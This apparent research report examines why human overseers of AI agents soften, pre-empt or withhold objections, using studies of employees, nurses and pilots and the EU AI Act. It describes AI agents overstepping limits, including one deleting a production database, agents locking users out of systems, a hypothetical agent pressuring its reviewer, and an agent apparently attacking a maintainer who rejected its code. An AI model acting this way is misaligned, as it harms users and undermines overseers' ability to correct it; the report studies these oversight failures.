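# Self-censorship and appeasement by people who oversee powerful AI systems

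## What overseers do, and how an objection goes unmade

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people check what an AI system does and have some power to correct or stop it. Legislators and companies rely on it heavily, but it works only if a person who sees a fault reports it clearly enough for someone to act. Overseers censor themselves when they see a fault and keep quiet, or mention it so mildly that nobody takes notice. They appease the other side when they give it something it wants in order to avoid its anger. Both habits are familiar from workplaces, but researchers know much less about whether people fall into them when supervising a powerful AI system, and how serious any resulting harm is.

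Few studies look directly at the people overseeing the most advanced systems. Most of the evidence comes from developers who supervise coding tools, from ordinary users, from paid participants in experiments, and from human hierarchies without AI. A finding about one of these groups may not apply to another.

In this report, an *overseer* is a person whose job includes checking an AI system's work and who can object to that work, correct it, refuse it or stop the system. An *objection* is any signal from an overseer that something is wrong, from a low rating to a stop order.

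### Raters, reviewers, evaluators and managers

Raters read a language model's answers and score them, or pick the better of two, and developers train the model to produce more of what scored well. A rater objects by giving a low score. One low score has little effect, but the scores together steer the training, so if many raters were too lenient about a certain fault, later models would reproduce it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who judge answers from an AI system that is usually but not always right, partly to learn how the best judges work so that developers could train later models on better feedback.

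Reviewers approve or refuse an AI agent's actions before they take effect. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%); only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or connecting to outside services, without looking closely. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers at large.

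Software is taking over part of the reviewer's job. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, began switching individual and team subscribers to a mode in which an automated classifier checks each action in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of whole plans. The company still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

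Evaluators test a model before release, and some do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. An evaluator's objection is a finding in a report, and it has no effect until somebody else retrains the model, restricts it or holds it back. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and "oversight" for detecting failures, remedying them and creating incentives against future ones. Red-teaming is oversight under these definitions, so it prevents harm only when someone with control acts on the result.

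Managers and officials can halt a system altogether, so their objections have the most effect. But they are also the furthest from the system's faults, and often depend on what raters, reviewers and evaluators report to them. They can also keep those people from raising objections. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a case from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The algorithm was a simple profiling tool, so the case is evidence about human hierarchies more than about powerful AI.

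### Four ways of holding back

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new hosting provider. An AI agent proposes to copy the records overnight, point the website at the copy, and then delete the original. The reviewer who must approve the plan sees that it deletes the original before anyone has tested the copy. Privately, she thinks the plan is unsafe and should not run. To object fully, she would refuse to approve it and explain that nobody has shown that the copy works and that the last step destroys the only fallback.

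*Softening* is stating an objection more weakly than the overseer privately holds it. The reviewer approves the plan and adds, "Looks good, might be worth a quick check of the backup at some point." She has pointed to the right fault, but nobody reading the comment would learn that she thinks the company could lose its customer records, and her approval lets the agent proceed.

In *pre-emption*, an overseer drops or reshapes an objection because of how she expects the other party to react. The reviewer has typed her refusal when she remembers that the agent answered her last one with two pages of confident rebuttal, and that the project lead complained about the delay. She deletes the refusal and asks whether the move could start an hour later, although nobody has put pressure on her this time.

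In *deference*, the overseer gives way to the other party's judgement or wishes despite still having a doubt. Here the reviewer does object, and the agent replies that the copying tool verifies every record. She is still not convinced, because a complete set of records can fail when the website uses it, but she writes "you know this system better than I do" and approves. If the reply had convinced her, her approval would have been a legitimate change of mind rather than deference.

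*Appeasement* is conceding something of substance to avoid another party's hostile reaction. A friendly tone or a word of thanks is not appeasement, because it concedes nothing of substance. For example, the reviewer might have meant to let only humans delete the original database, but given the agent permission because she expected it to work around her or report her to management as an obstacle if she refused. The agent would then have a power she thinks it should not have, and would keep it after the job ended.

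The four overlap in practice. A reviewer who weakens a comment because she dreads the reply has both softened and pre-empted. The definitions also leave open who "the other party" is. It may be the agent, or just as easily the project lead or the colleague who chose the agent and is proud of it. The same mild comment on the same plan can therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

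Some objections come out weak because the tool limits what a reviewer can record, even when she hasn't softened anything herself. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend that permission systems let people distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. A reviewer who can only deny the next command can block a deletion, for example, but can't record that the plan itself is unsound.

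### Not noticing, and noticing without reporting

The approval log records "approved" both for the reviewer who deleted her refusal and for a reviewer who never spotted the problem.

It is hard to tell from outside whether an overseer trusted an agent too much or saw a danger and said nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began destroying the site's live environment, including a database with years of course data. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his hosting provider. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he blamed his own over-reliance on the agent, but the agent's list of commands would look the same if he had seen the danger and said nothing.

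*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers a clearer case of overseers who had no objection to withhold because they hadn't noticed a problem. Its 36 participants oversaw the work of AI agents. They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but none of their checks gave them the particular evidence they needed to discover a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a good deal.

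Anthropic's own experiment is harder to interpret. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits Anthropic's explanation that people start to approve prompts by reflex. But the study recorded only whether testers approved the command, so it can't distinguish those who never read it from those who read it, felt uneasy, and approved it anyway because no real person owned the code.

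*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, or picking out signals of trouble, and intervention, or deliberate planning and action. An overseer who withholds an objection has succeeded at monitoring but has not begun to intervene. This division suggests two measures. The *detection rate* is the share of real faults that the overseer privately notices, and the *voicing rate* is the share of those noticed faults that the overseer reports. A team that checks carefully but has a culture of silence would have a high detection rate and a low voicing rate. The reverse would be true of an outspoken team that only skims.

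Estimating the voicing rate requires some access to what overseers privately thought, for instance by asking them a confidential question before they decide. Ordinary monitoring rarely includes such a question. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests indicators such as an error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and also proposes planting anomalies to test whether operators respond. Planted faults are useful because the tester knows exactly how many there were, but the number that operators report still depends on both how many they notice and how often they speak up about them. Many teams lack the records for even this count, because only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit what their agents do. Softened objections are also hard to count, since a researcher has to decide whether a remark about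 checking the backup "at some point" is a report at all.

Bad outcomes can also occur when an overseer sees the fault and is willing to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, distinguishes errors that go unnoticed from failures that are visible but leave no meaningful opportunity to stop the action. The second kind accounts for 60 of its 695 items. An overseer in that situation can object and still be too late, so the damage is not evidence that she held back.

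### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of what it calls automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because it comes from a machine.

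The article covers what overseers understand and the powers they hold, but not whether they will feel free to use those powers. It does not mention pressure, fear of reprisal or reluctance to object. Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems, comes a little closer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Article 26 does not spell out whether support includes protection from an annoyed superior. Deployers must also suspend a system when they have reason to think it may present a risk, but a reviewer's concern gives them no such reason if she keeps it to herself.

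The law also leaves overseers much discretion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. That gap may signal unfairness by the provider's own benchmark, but the overseer or her supervisor will often have to judge whether it really is unfair. An objection based on such a judgement is easier to drop than one based on a broken rule.

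The EDPS has been more direct than the legislators, acknowledging in a 2025 paper that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system turns out to have been right. Its 2026 checklist asks for a formal mechanism that lets operators halt an entire system "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and creates no legal duty.

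Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards, without which companies could not show that they comply. As of December 2026, the Act's bans on certain practices, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models do apply. Even in 2028, Article 14 would probably not help the reviewer in the database example, because moving an ordinary company's customer records is not among the high-risk uses.

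### Five views of the problem

People who have thought about why overseers fail disagree about which of these failures matters most and what causes it. Some expect overseers to grow afraid of a powerful AI and hold back with it, as subordinates do with a superior who can hurt them. Others think overseers will soften their judgement out of courtesy and sympathy rather than fear, because people carry their manners over to machines that talk. A third group thinks people are blunt with AI but fail because they trust it too much to doubt it. A fourth thinks overseers do withhold objections, but because they fear their employer. A fifth holds that considerate treatment of AI systems, and even some concessions to them, can make oversight work better.

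## Why people withhold objections from those with power over them

Predictions about how overseers will treat a powerful AI are mostly based on how people treat powerful people. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this in offices, hospitals and cockpits since the mid-twentieth century. Nobody in the studies below was supervising an AI, but some had a job much like an overseer's. Employers expected nurses and co-pilots, for example, to catch mistakes by the doctors and captains who outranked them.

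### How silence spreads through an organisation

When many people in an organisation keep quiet about the same problem, individual shyness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used their title phrase for the widespread withholding of concerns by members of an organisation, and argued that employees work out together whether it is safe to speak. For example, a manager might snap at someone who raised a problem, and those who saw it tell others, including newcomers, who learn to expect the same. Eventually most of the staff believe that speaking up is dangerous or changes nothing, although few of them have tried it. Morrison and Milliken expected this to happen most in centralised organisations and in those whose managers differ demographically from the people under them.

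Silence can also sustain itself. If employees say nothing because they think managers won't respond, the managers have nothing to respond to, and the employees conclude that they were right. Morrison and Milliken suggested that such employees may become apathetic and withdraw.

Their 2000 paper proposed a theory but did not test it. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, an article for a wider audience, they cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

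In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked full time in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries while studying part time for an MBA. Of these, 34 (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important. Only 51% said they were generally comfortable speaking up in their current organisation.

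What they held back was often the kind of thing an overseer exists to report. The competence or performance of a colleague or boss came up most, in 37.5% of interviews, followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance, in 35%. One man at a non-profit said that staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process. Most interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence, and the researchers sorted their fears and beliefs into five groups:

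| What the interviewee feared or believed | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| Speaking up would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| They would face retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Speaking up would upset or embarrass someone, or get them into trouble | 20% |

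Interviewees also mentioned their own inexperience or junior rank (32.5%), a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation (30%) and a distant or unsupportive supervisor (20%).

More people worried about their reputation than about punishment, but the two are hard to separate. Milliken and colleagues describe how being labeled a "troublemaker" could hurt someone's career even if nobody decided to punish her. Her colleagues start to hear ordinary questions as attacks, leave her out of discussions and stop cooperating with her, so her work gets worse and her career suffers. The researchers inferred this chain from interviews and did not observe it directly.

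The interviews fit the idea that silence is collective. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt uneasy about raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from colleagues' experiences rather than their own. One woman at a financial firm knew a colleague had taken an issue to the boss and been told not to expect anything more, so she never tried.

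A sample of 40 mostly young employees from one business school can't show how common silence is in general. The 85% figure may be too high, because MBA students are probably more ambitious than most workers, and some older studies found that ambitious subordinates filter what they tell their superiors the most. But the interviewees were describing their own past conduct, and the researchers point out that MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up, which would lower the figure.

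### Resignation, self-protection and concern for others

In the previous section, a reviewer typed a refusal to let an AI agent delete a customer database, then erased her message. She might have erased it because she expected the project lead to go ahead anyway, because she was worried about her job, or because she didn't want to embarrass the colleague who had set up the agent. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero distinguish these kinds of silence in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (2003). They call silence *acquiescent* when it comes from resignation, *defensive* when it comes from fear and protects the person staying silent, and *prosocial* when it protects somebody else.

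All three look the same from outside. Van Dyne and colleagues argue that observers are more likely to misjudge why a person stays silent than why she speaks. A manager could easily mistake resignation for contentment. He might also promise that nobody will suffer for raising concerns, but that would do little for staff who were never afraid and only thought he wouldn't listen.

Both the MBA interviews and a 33-country survey show that fear is one of several motives of similar weight, and it does not seem to be the leading one. In *International differences in employee silence motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) asked 8,222 employees why they withheld their views at work. On a seven-point scale, concern for others averaged 3.60, resignation 3.53 and fear 3.21. Selfish motives, such as guarding a knowledge advantage or avoiding extra work, came last at 2.58. The gaps between the top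 three are small compared with the differences between individuals, and people who scored high on fear also tended to score high on resignation. Concern for others came first in the survey but last among the five fears in the MBA interviews, so the ranking probably depends on how researchers ask.

Managers in the survey by Knoll and colleagues scored almost the same as other employees on every motive for silence, perhaps because most managers also have someone above them. Employees in societies with greater "power distance", meaning that power was shared more unequally, reported more silence out of resignation and concern for others, but the link between power distance and silence out of fear was weak and not statistically significant.

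A person can also speak up often and still hold back a lot. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much people speak up and how much they withhold. Speaking up was more strongly associated with believing it would have an impact, while silence was more strongly associated with a lack of *psychological safety*, the sense that one can speak without punishment or humiliation. The pattern held in a study that followed employees over six months. Another meta-analysis, *When Is Silence Golden?*, also found that psychological safety explained a large share of the variation in silence, though the associations differed by form of silence.

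These results are a problem for judging oversight by counting objections. A reviewer might leave 20 comments a day about naming and formatting but keep quiet about the one plan she considers dangerous. She would seem outspoken to her employer, and even her voicing rate would look high, because it counts trivial and serious faults equally.

### Rules that employees take for granted

People stay quiet even under bosses who have never punished anyone, which fear of a particular boss can't explain. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, suggested that employees hold general, taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then surveyed other employees to check for the same beliefs, and developed questionnaires to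 measure five of them. These five beliefs helped predict who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known causes.

The website Agility Visual lists the beliefs with sample wordings:

- Someone who helped to create a process will probably take offence if others suggest changing it.
- You shouldn't raise a problem unless you have solid data or a clear solution.
- Raising a problem with your boss in front of more senior people makes your boss look bad.
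- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of the group by speaking up without warning.
- Speaking up is bad for your career.

Only the last of these reasons is plainly about punishment, while the others are closer to manners. *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, from the trade publisher Ragan, quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people often don't experience their reluctance to speak up as fear, and that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place."

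A conscientious overseer who believes she needs solid data before objecting may stay silent, because she will often suspect a problem long before she can prove it. The reviewer in the database example knows only that nobody has tested the copy. If she believes that a proper objection needs evidence or an alternative plan, she may wait until the original is gone. She could also avoid criticising an agent in front of the colleague who configured it if she believes that criticising a process offends its creator. A tolerant manager wouldn't necessarily change either habit, because neither depends on how that manager has behaved.

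### The reluctance to pass on bad news

People hesitate to share bad news even when the recipient has no power over them. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated it. Participants were told they would be comparing deodorants. During the task, each overheard a message that someone named Glenn Lester should call home at once because there was very good or very bad news for him. Lester then walked in. Nine participants gave him the whole message straight away when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. When the news was bad, participants were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what sort of news it was.

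That omission is a small case of softening. The participants passed on a true message but left out the part that conveyed how serious the matter was. They had not caused the bad news and Lester could do nothing to them, so the ordinary discomfort of the situation was enough to make them leave it out.

Researchers disagree about what the discomfort is. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson thought people were mainly protecting their image. They had participants give test results to a test-taker who was secretly working with the researchers. According to The Decision Lab, participants were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones when they believed the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror, but the delay disappeared when they believed they couldn't be seen. If they had been distressed on the test-taker's behalf, being seen should have made no difference.

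Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found instead that fear of distressing the recipient was by far the best predictor of reluctance to share news. Fear of blame had a small effect, and fear of looking bad had no detectable effect. Students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result, that it decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend wanted to know it. They rated their reluctance to share the result at 5.44 out of 7 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It didn't matter whether the friend got in touch in person, by text or by email.

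Bond and Anderson timed what people did with strangers, while Dibble's students reported how they would feel about a friend. But closeness alone doesn't seem to determine how much people hesitate. In an earlier experiment with 165 participants, described in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble (2008) had people deliver a good or bad score on a fake test in person. They delayed over bad scores about equally with friends and strangers, and they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. An overseer who writes "this may just be a quirk of my setup" above a serious finding is similarly casting doubt on bad news while delivering it.

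The disagreement matters when the recipient is not a person. People who hold back to protect their image should stop when they think the recipient can't form an opinion of them, while those who hold back to spare the recipient should stop when they think it can't be hurt. Both theories depend on how the messenger reacts to the recipient, not on whether it really has opinions or feelings.

Objecting to somebody's work is probably harder than passing on a message, as people had to do with the bad news for Glenn Lester, because an overseer's objection is her own judgement and the recipient can dispute it. Hierarchy adds to the difficulty. Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors.

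### Power that works without a command

In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), the political scientist Carl Friedrich described how power can operate without orders. Under his "rule of anticipated reactions", people who are subject to someone's influence predict how that person will react and adjust what they do beforehand. For example, a civil servant may abandon a proposal because she expects the minister to reject it. The minister has issued no instruction and may never learn that the proposal existed. Economists have modeled a related pattern in which "yes men" report whatever they think the boss already believes.

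Pre-emption, as this report uses the term, is Friedrich's rule applied to objections. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that this rule makes power hard to study. An observer would normally look for a demand followed by compliance to see whether one person has power over another. Under Friedrich's rule, people comply first, and there may never be a demand. So if nobody in a workplace ever threatens a dissenter, people there might be speaking freely, or they might not dare to dissent.

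The civil servant's prediction can also be wrong. She then gives way to wishes the minister doesn't have, and the minister, unaware of the mistake, can't correct it. So a subordinate can hold back even when the powerful party isn't hostile, or isn't even aware of her.

The same feature makes the rule easy to misuse as an explanation. A theorist can attribute any silence to an anticipated reaction, even when people are silent because they agree or have noticed nothing. Researchers can test the claim only by measuring what reactions people expect, or by changing those expectations and seeing whether people speak more.

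Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan came close to such a test in a paper published in 2015. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), they ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. People who felt they had little power relative to others at work withheld more, but the effect was much weaker when they saw their supervisor as open to input. This suggests that people with little power stay silent partly because of what they expect the powerful person to do, as Friedrich's rule implies. The surveys alone can't establish this, because a supervisor may seem more open to employees who already speak freely, but the experiment makes that objection less serious.

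Other research also links what subordinates report to how their superiors behave. Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility in the 1980s. According to The Decision Lab, employees who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive were less likely to distort information they passed upward. Employees who were unsure what their role required distorted it more. *Suffering in Silence* uses three studies of subordinates to link abusive supervision to fear, and fear to defensive silence.

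Morrison (2022) reviewed 158 papers in *Employee Voice and Silence* and noted evidence that employees speak up most when their relationship with their leader is neither distant nor very close. Employees who are very close to their leader risk damaging that relationship by objecting. Morrison also found that the standard questionnaires measure suggestions and problems in general, but don't cover misconduct or fraud. This gap matters for oversight because it means researchers know least about the objections that would be hardest to make.

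### Nurses and an unsafe order

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment that observed how 22 American hospital nurses behaved, rather than relying on their own accounts in a questionnaire. A man telephoned each nurse while she was working alone on the ward during an evening shift, and gave the name of a doctor she had never met. He told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he would sign the paperwork when he arrived. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, hospital rules did not allow nurses to accept such an order by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. The researchers had invented Astroten and filled the capsules with a harmless sugar.

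Of the 22 nurses, 21 prepared the dose and set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Hofling's team had also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 qualified nurses and all 21 student nurses said they wouldn't give the drug. People asked about an imaginary order evidently predicted poorly what nurses would do with a real one, which is a reason for caution about Dibble's exam scenario and every other study that relies on imagined situations.

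Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence of obedience, but it also shows how hard it is to separate silence from inattention. When the experimenters interviewed the 21 nurses who had complied, 11 said they had noticed the dose was too high, and 10 said they hadn't. If those answers are accurate and the one nurse who refused had also noticed, 12 of the 22 nurses detected the overdose and one of them acted on it, a detection rate of about 55% and a voicing rate of about 8%. But the nurses had just learned that they had nearly given a patient an overdose, and some may have preferred to say they had missed the label.

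Even the nurses who overlooked the dose must have known they were taking a telephone order from a stranger. Many explained afterwards that doctors often phoned in orders and became annoyed when nurses insisted on the rules. The nurses therefore had reason to expect annoyance if they objected, although this caller had not threatened them.

Eleven years later Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried the experiment again with 18 nurses and got the opposite result. Their caller ordered about three times the recommended dose of Valium, and 16 of the 18 nurses did not go through with it. Rank and Jacobson had changed several features that they thought made the original unrealistic:

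- The nurses knew Valium well, so they could judge for themselves that the dose was excessive. Nobody had any experience of Astroten.
- The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, whom the nurses could try to reach.
- The nurses were free to talk to colleagues before acting.

Rank and Jacobson also thought that nurses had become more willing to challenge doctors, had gained self-esteem, and had more reason to fear a malpractice suit. Fear of a lawsuit would make refusal the safer choice, so fear can lead people to object as well as keep them silent.

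The studies differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most. The chance to consult a colleague is a plausible cause, because a nurse who hears a second person call the dose wrong no longer has to rely on her own doubt alone to challenge a doctor's authority. Knowing the drug is just as plausible, though it would have worked differently, by helping nurses to detect the error and feel sure about it. The two studies do show that the obedience in the first was not a fixed trait of nurses. Nurses given the same kind of order by the same kind of superior mostly complied in one setting and mostly refused in the other.

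### Junior pilots who hint

An airline captain outranks the first officer, who is supposed to watch for the captain's mistakes. Cockpit voice recorders let investigators hear how first officers raise concerns in the minutes before an accident.

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 began its take-off from a snowy runway in Washington. The first officer thought the instruments looked wrong and said so more than once. The captain told him they were right. The first officer disagreed, then said that maybe they were right, and a moment later said he didn't know. He never told the captain to stop. Ice had distorted the engine readings, and the engines were producing too little thrust. The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, and 78 people died. In this report's terms, he detected the fault, softened his objection, and then deferred while still in doubt.

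In a 1988 paper, the linguist Charlotte Linde analysed transcripts from aviation accidents and simulator flights. She measured *mitigation*, meaning how indirect or tentative a remark is. Crew members mitigated more when speaking to superiors than superiors did when speaking to them. Captains were less likely to take up a new topic or adopt a suggestion when it was heavily mitigated. Crews mitigated less once they recognised that they had a problem or an emergency, but an early warning usually comes from one person before the rest of the crew agree that anything is wrong, when a hint is most likely and most easily missed.

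In the late 1990s, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu, who studied crew communication for NASA, gave captains and first officers written scenarios, such as an aircraft heading towards a storm, and asked what they would say to get the other pilot to act. Captains mostly chose commands, while first officers mostly chose hints. A first officer might comment that the storm on the radar looked nasty, for instance, leaving the captain to work out that the first officer wanted to turn. Both groups rated hints among the least effective ways of speaking, so first officers weren't choosing them for their effectiveness. The scenarios were imaginary, but the pattern matches what Linde found on the recordings.

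In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, conducted a larger review of 37 major accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84%). The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally take roughly equal turns. Where the Board could establish how long the crew had flown together, 73% of the accidents happened on the crew's first day together and 44% on its first flight.

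These figures fit the idea that juniors hold back from correcting captains, particularly captains whose reactions they can't yet predict, but they don't prove it. The Board's category combines failing to monitor with failing to challenge, so a first officer who missed the captain's error counts the same as one who saw it and said nothing. Captains may also take the controls more often in bad weather, and new crews may coordinate poorly for reasons unrelated to deference. Because the review covered only accidents, it left out flights on which a first officer hinted and the captain understood, and flights on which an unchallenged error did no harm. The 84% therefore can't be used to estimate how much more dangerous a flight becomes when a junior pilot keeps quiet. Airlines took the problem seriously enough to train crews to challenge captains.

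### The conditions that recur

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these studies, although the evidence for some is much better than for others.

*Dependence* means that a potential objector needs something the other party controls, such as information, cooperation, a good assignment or a job. The MBA students worried about losing the goodwill of people they relied on to get their work done, and Morrison, See and Pan found more silence among people who felt powerless.

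*Fear of reprisal* is separate from dependence, because a person can depend on someone she trusts. The reprisal may be formal, like a dismissal, or informal, like a reputation for being difficult. Fear can keep people silent even when reprisal is unlikely, because they act on the reaction they expect. People who feel powerless withhold less when they see their supervisor as open, which is the best evidence that these expectations matter.

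*Belief that speaking is useless* can silence someone who isn't afraid. In the 33-country survey, resignation scored higher than fear. The first officer of Flight 90 had some reason to believe this by the end, because he had raised his doubt and the captain had dismissed it.

The evidence is weakest for *having no colleague to consult*. It comes mainly from comparing two small studies of nurses that also differed in other ways. In a two-person cockpit, a first officer who wants to challenge the captain has no other colleague to consult. Colleagues can also discourage people from objecting. Most of the MBA students who kept quiet believed that their colleagues shared their unease, and some had learned from those colleagues to keep quiet. A colleague probably helps only if she is willing to say that she sees the problem too.

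None of the four conditions is necessary for milder forms of holding back. Rosen and Tesser's participants didn't depend on Glenn Lester and had nothing to fear from him, yet most of them left out the bad part of the message they had for him. People could therefore soften their objections to an AI system even when none of these conditions is present. The conditions can also involve different parties. For example, a reviewer may depend on her employer, expect no reprisal from the AI agent she is checking, and think it useless to argue with either of them.

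## The view that overseers will fear a powerful AI

The nurses, co-pilots and employees in those studies held back in front of people who had power over them. If AI systems gain similar power over the people who check them, overseers might hold back too. In its strongest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People withhold objections from anyone who can hurt them, will remember what they said, or can do without them.
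2. AI systems are gaining these three powers over the people who oversee them.
3. Overseers will come to expect that a system might use these powers against someone who objects.
4. Therefore, overseers will increasingly withhold objections from AI systems.

Research on human hierarchies supports the first premise fairly well, although fear was only one of several motives for silence. The third premise is easy to overlook. An electricity company can hurt its customers, keeps records on them and can do without any one of them, but they complain freely because they don't expect it to cut them off for complaining. Overseers could also object freely to a powerful AI system, as long as they think objecting won't change how it treats them.

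The argument applies even if the AI is not hostile. Under Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, people adjust their behavior to the reaction they predict, even when they predict wrongly. A developer could build a system that never retaliates, and its overseers might still hold back if they didn't believe the developer.

The most direct support for this view would be testimony from evaluators or AI lab staff who toned down criticism because they thought a model might read it. The evidence below comes mainly from volunteer programmers, participants in lab experiments and ordinary users, few of whom had the job of supervising an advanced system.

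### How an AI system could gain power over its overseers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and thinking. Workers can strike, for example, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them. As AI replaces human labour, people lose this leverage and could come to depend on AI systems that no longer depend on them, even if no AI system seeks power and capabilities never jump suddenly. Oversight would also weaken, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that don't, and AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to follow closely.

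An overseer in such an economy would have little bargaining power. A reviewer whose refusals slow down a profitable agent would know that the company could replace her with an automated check. But none of the six core claims that Kulveit and colleagues make is about overseers falling silent, so that conclusion requires a further inference. It would be the reviewer's employer that replaced her, in response to competition, so she could reasonably fear for her job without fearing the AI.

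AI agents can also harm the people they work for. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, a blog post by hadad (2026), criticises agents that act against a user when they object to a task, instead of declining it. In one of its examples, an AI locked someone out of their own company's system for more than 24 hours. If the same thing happened in a hospital, hadad warns, doctors could lose access to medical records during critical procedures. The post also gives a reason to doubt that AI systems will keep this sort of power, because business customers would switch to products that don't lock them out. Customers who can switch therefore have less to fear than those who can't.

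Memory is the easiest of the three powers to demonstrate. Some agents keep files between sessions, and a later model may find public criticism of an earlier one in its training data or through a web search. An agent can also publish its own account of a dispute, and other people and AI systems will find it.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. People download it about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make the library faster. Matplotlib had been receiving a lot of poor AI-written code, so its maintainers required every submission to involve a human who could show that they understood the change. Shambaugh closed the agent's submission and considered doing so routine.

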